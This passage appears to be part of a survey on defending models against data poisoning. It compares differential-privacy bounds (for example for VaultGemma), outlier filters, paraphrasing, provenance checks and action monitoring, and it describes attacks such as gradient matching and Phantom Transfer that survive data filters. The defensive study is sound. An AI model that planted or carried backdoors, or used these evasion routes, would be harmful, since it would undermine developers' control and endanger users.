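Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It limits the effect of any one sample on the trained model, so it also limits the effect of poisoned samples. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) studies this idea. In the usual method, DP-SGD, the training program shortens any sample's gradient that exceeds a maximum length and adds random noise to each update.

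*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let P₀ be the probability that training on clean data produces a model with some unwanted behaviour, and P₁ the probability after one sample has changed. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such behaviour and every such change,

P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₀ + δ

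A defender can apply this inequality once per poison. For k poisons, the result is

P_k ≤ e^(kε) · P₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The number of poisons is in the exponent, so the guarantee weakens exponentially.

*VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained with differential privacy, gives a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table is based on the assumption that clean training would produce the unwanted behaviour once in a million runs.

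| Poisoned sequences | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 or more | 100% |

For 250 sequences, the multiplier e^(kε) is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, so the guarantee gives no useful bound. The multiplier would be even larger for 250 documents of 1,680 tokens, which would fill about 410 sequences. To stop 250 poisoned sequences from raising the probability more than tenfold, ε would have to be about 0.009, over 200 times smaller than VaultGemma's, and δ would have to be smaller still.

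This calculation holds for any private training method, so its bound can be looser than necessary for a particular one. The 2026 paper on backdoor robustness computes the joint effect of several poisons directly from the noise level and the sampling rate, which gives tighter bounds in its experiments on small images. That method would probably still not give VaultGemma a useful guarantee at 250 poisons. The training settings in the VaultGemma report imply that each sequence took part in about four updates on average, so 250 poisoned sequences would have had about 1,000 chances to influence the model.

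Even if the guarantee is empty, the noise may still disrupt the attack. But the noise lowers the model's performance either way. VaultGemma scored 39% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, compared with 61% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. Part of that gap may come from differences in the training data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that VaultGemma has no exactly matched non-private counterpart.

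That paper fine-tunes models with ε = 8 and ε = 16. At ε = 8, a single poisoned sequence can multiply the probability by almost 3,000, so these settings offer little provable protection against poisoning.

### Defences tested against attacks

Most defences are supported by tests against particular attacks rather than by proof. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter, which removes images whose features look unusual for their class, on a dataset with 2,000 gradient-matched poisons. When the filter discarded 500 images, it caught 248 poisons, compared with about 200 expected from random removal. When it discarded 1,000, it caught 467, compared with 400 expected from random removal.

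De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) suggest in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that many filters catch feature-collision poisons but may miss gradient-matched ones because they look only at the features in a network's last layer. Their filter compares each image's features with the average for every class at many layers, and removes the image if it is closest to a class other than its label. They report that it outperformed earlier defences in every setting they tested. They tested it on crafted poisons and victims who reuse a pretrained network, so the results don't show how well it would work when the victim trains from scratch.

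Geiping and colleagues also tested the noise used in differential privacy as a defence. Adding enough noise to reduce the success rate of gradient matching to below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points. To save computation, they limited the size of the gradient for each batch rather than each sample, so the test measures the effect of noise but provides no formal guarantee. An attacker who knew the noise level could recover some of the lost success by adding similar noise while crafting the poisons. Assuming an all-knowing attacker is therefore useful even outside a proof, because testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence can make the defence look better than it is.

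*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poisons in text data that a defender can't filter out even knowing precisely how the attacker placed them. The attack adapts subliminal learning so that it no longer depends on which model produced the data or which model trains on it. The poisons survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. Draganov and colleagues recommend also inspecting the trained model.

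Paraphrasing works against some poisons. In a test by Graf and colleagues, it removed most triggers, but where a document paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer's content survived 70% of the time. Paraphrasing would therefore break most of the links between trigger and answer that create the backdoor, but leave much of the harmful text in the training data.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) tries to fix this for fine-tuning data by giving the rewriting model harmless samples to draw on. It proves, under its assumptions, that these samples make a harmless result more likely, and reports success against poisons with and without triggers. The results from *Phantom Transfer* are a reason not to assume the method also works against poisons whose effect doesn't depend on visible content.

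Provenance checks depend on where a sample came from, so fluent writing doesn't help a poisoned sample pass. Graf and colleagues propose three: removing or separately filtering comments, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page to flag new comments. They didn't test these, but their counts of comment pages suggest that the second would affect only about 0.8% of all pages. That check wouldn't stop an attacker who opens accounts or owns a website.

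The table gives the likely effect of each defence on hand-written and crafted poisons.

| Defence | Hand-written poisons | Crafted poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Voting among separate models | Stops them up to the certified number | Stops them up to the certified number |
| Differential privacy | Provable limit for a handful only | Same limit; enough noise weakens gradient matching at a high cost in accuracy |
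| Outlier filtering of images | Can catch obviously wrong labels | Close to chance against gradient matching |
| Detectors trained on one tool's output | Little effect | Very effective against that tool, as with Nightshade |
| Quality filtering of text | Removes fluent comments about as often as ordinary ones | Caught all the random-looking gradient-matched text |
| Rewriting of text | Removes most artificial triggers but keeps most fluent claims | Probably removes token-by-token patterns; untested on gradient-matched text |
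| Provenance checks | Stop either kind if it arrives by a route the check covers | Same |

*Phantom Transfer* fits neither column well, because a language model writes the poisons without gradients and without openly demonstrating the behaviour.

### Spending a limited budget

A defender who has to choose between these measures needs an estimate of expected loss:

expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted) × damage

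Assuming an all-knowing attacker in effect sets both probabilities to 1. This favours the defences with the strongest proofs, which also have some of the largest drawbacks. A company that accepted a 20-point loss of accuracy to stop gradient matching would give every user a less accurate model, even if no one ever attacked.

There is still a case for being somewhat pessimistic about the attacker's budget. Nobody has good data on how often attackers try, and estimates of what is too difficult go out of date quickly, as they did when gradient matching replaced MetaPoison. Correcting an underestimate can also be expensive, since it may mean retraining the model.

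A reasonable compromise is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works but has only a realistic level of access to the training data. A developer usually can't tell whether an outsider has learned the architecture or the filtering rules, so a defence shouldn't depend on keeping them secret. Access is easier to measure and control. For instance, the developer can limit how many samples one contractor can add without review, or what share of the corpus comes from pages that strangers can edit.

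Some of the budget should go to limiting the damage from poisoned data that gets through. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes monitoring an agent's actions as more practical than relying on clean data, especially when the trigger is ordinary text that the developer can't remove from requests without making the agent less useful. A monitor can block a malicious command without identifying the trigger or the documents that trained the model to respond to it.
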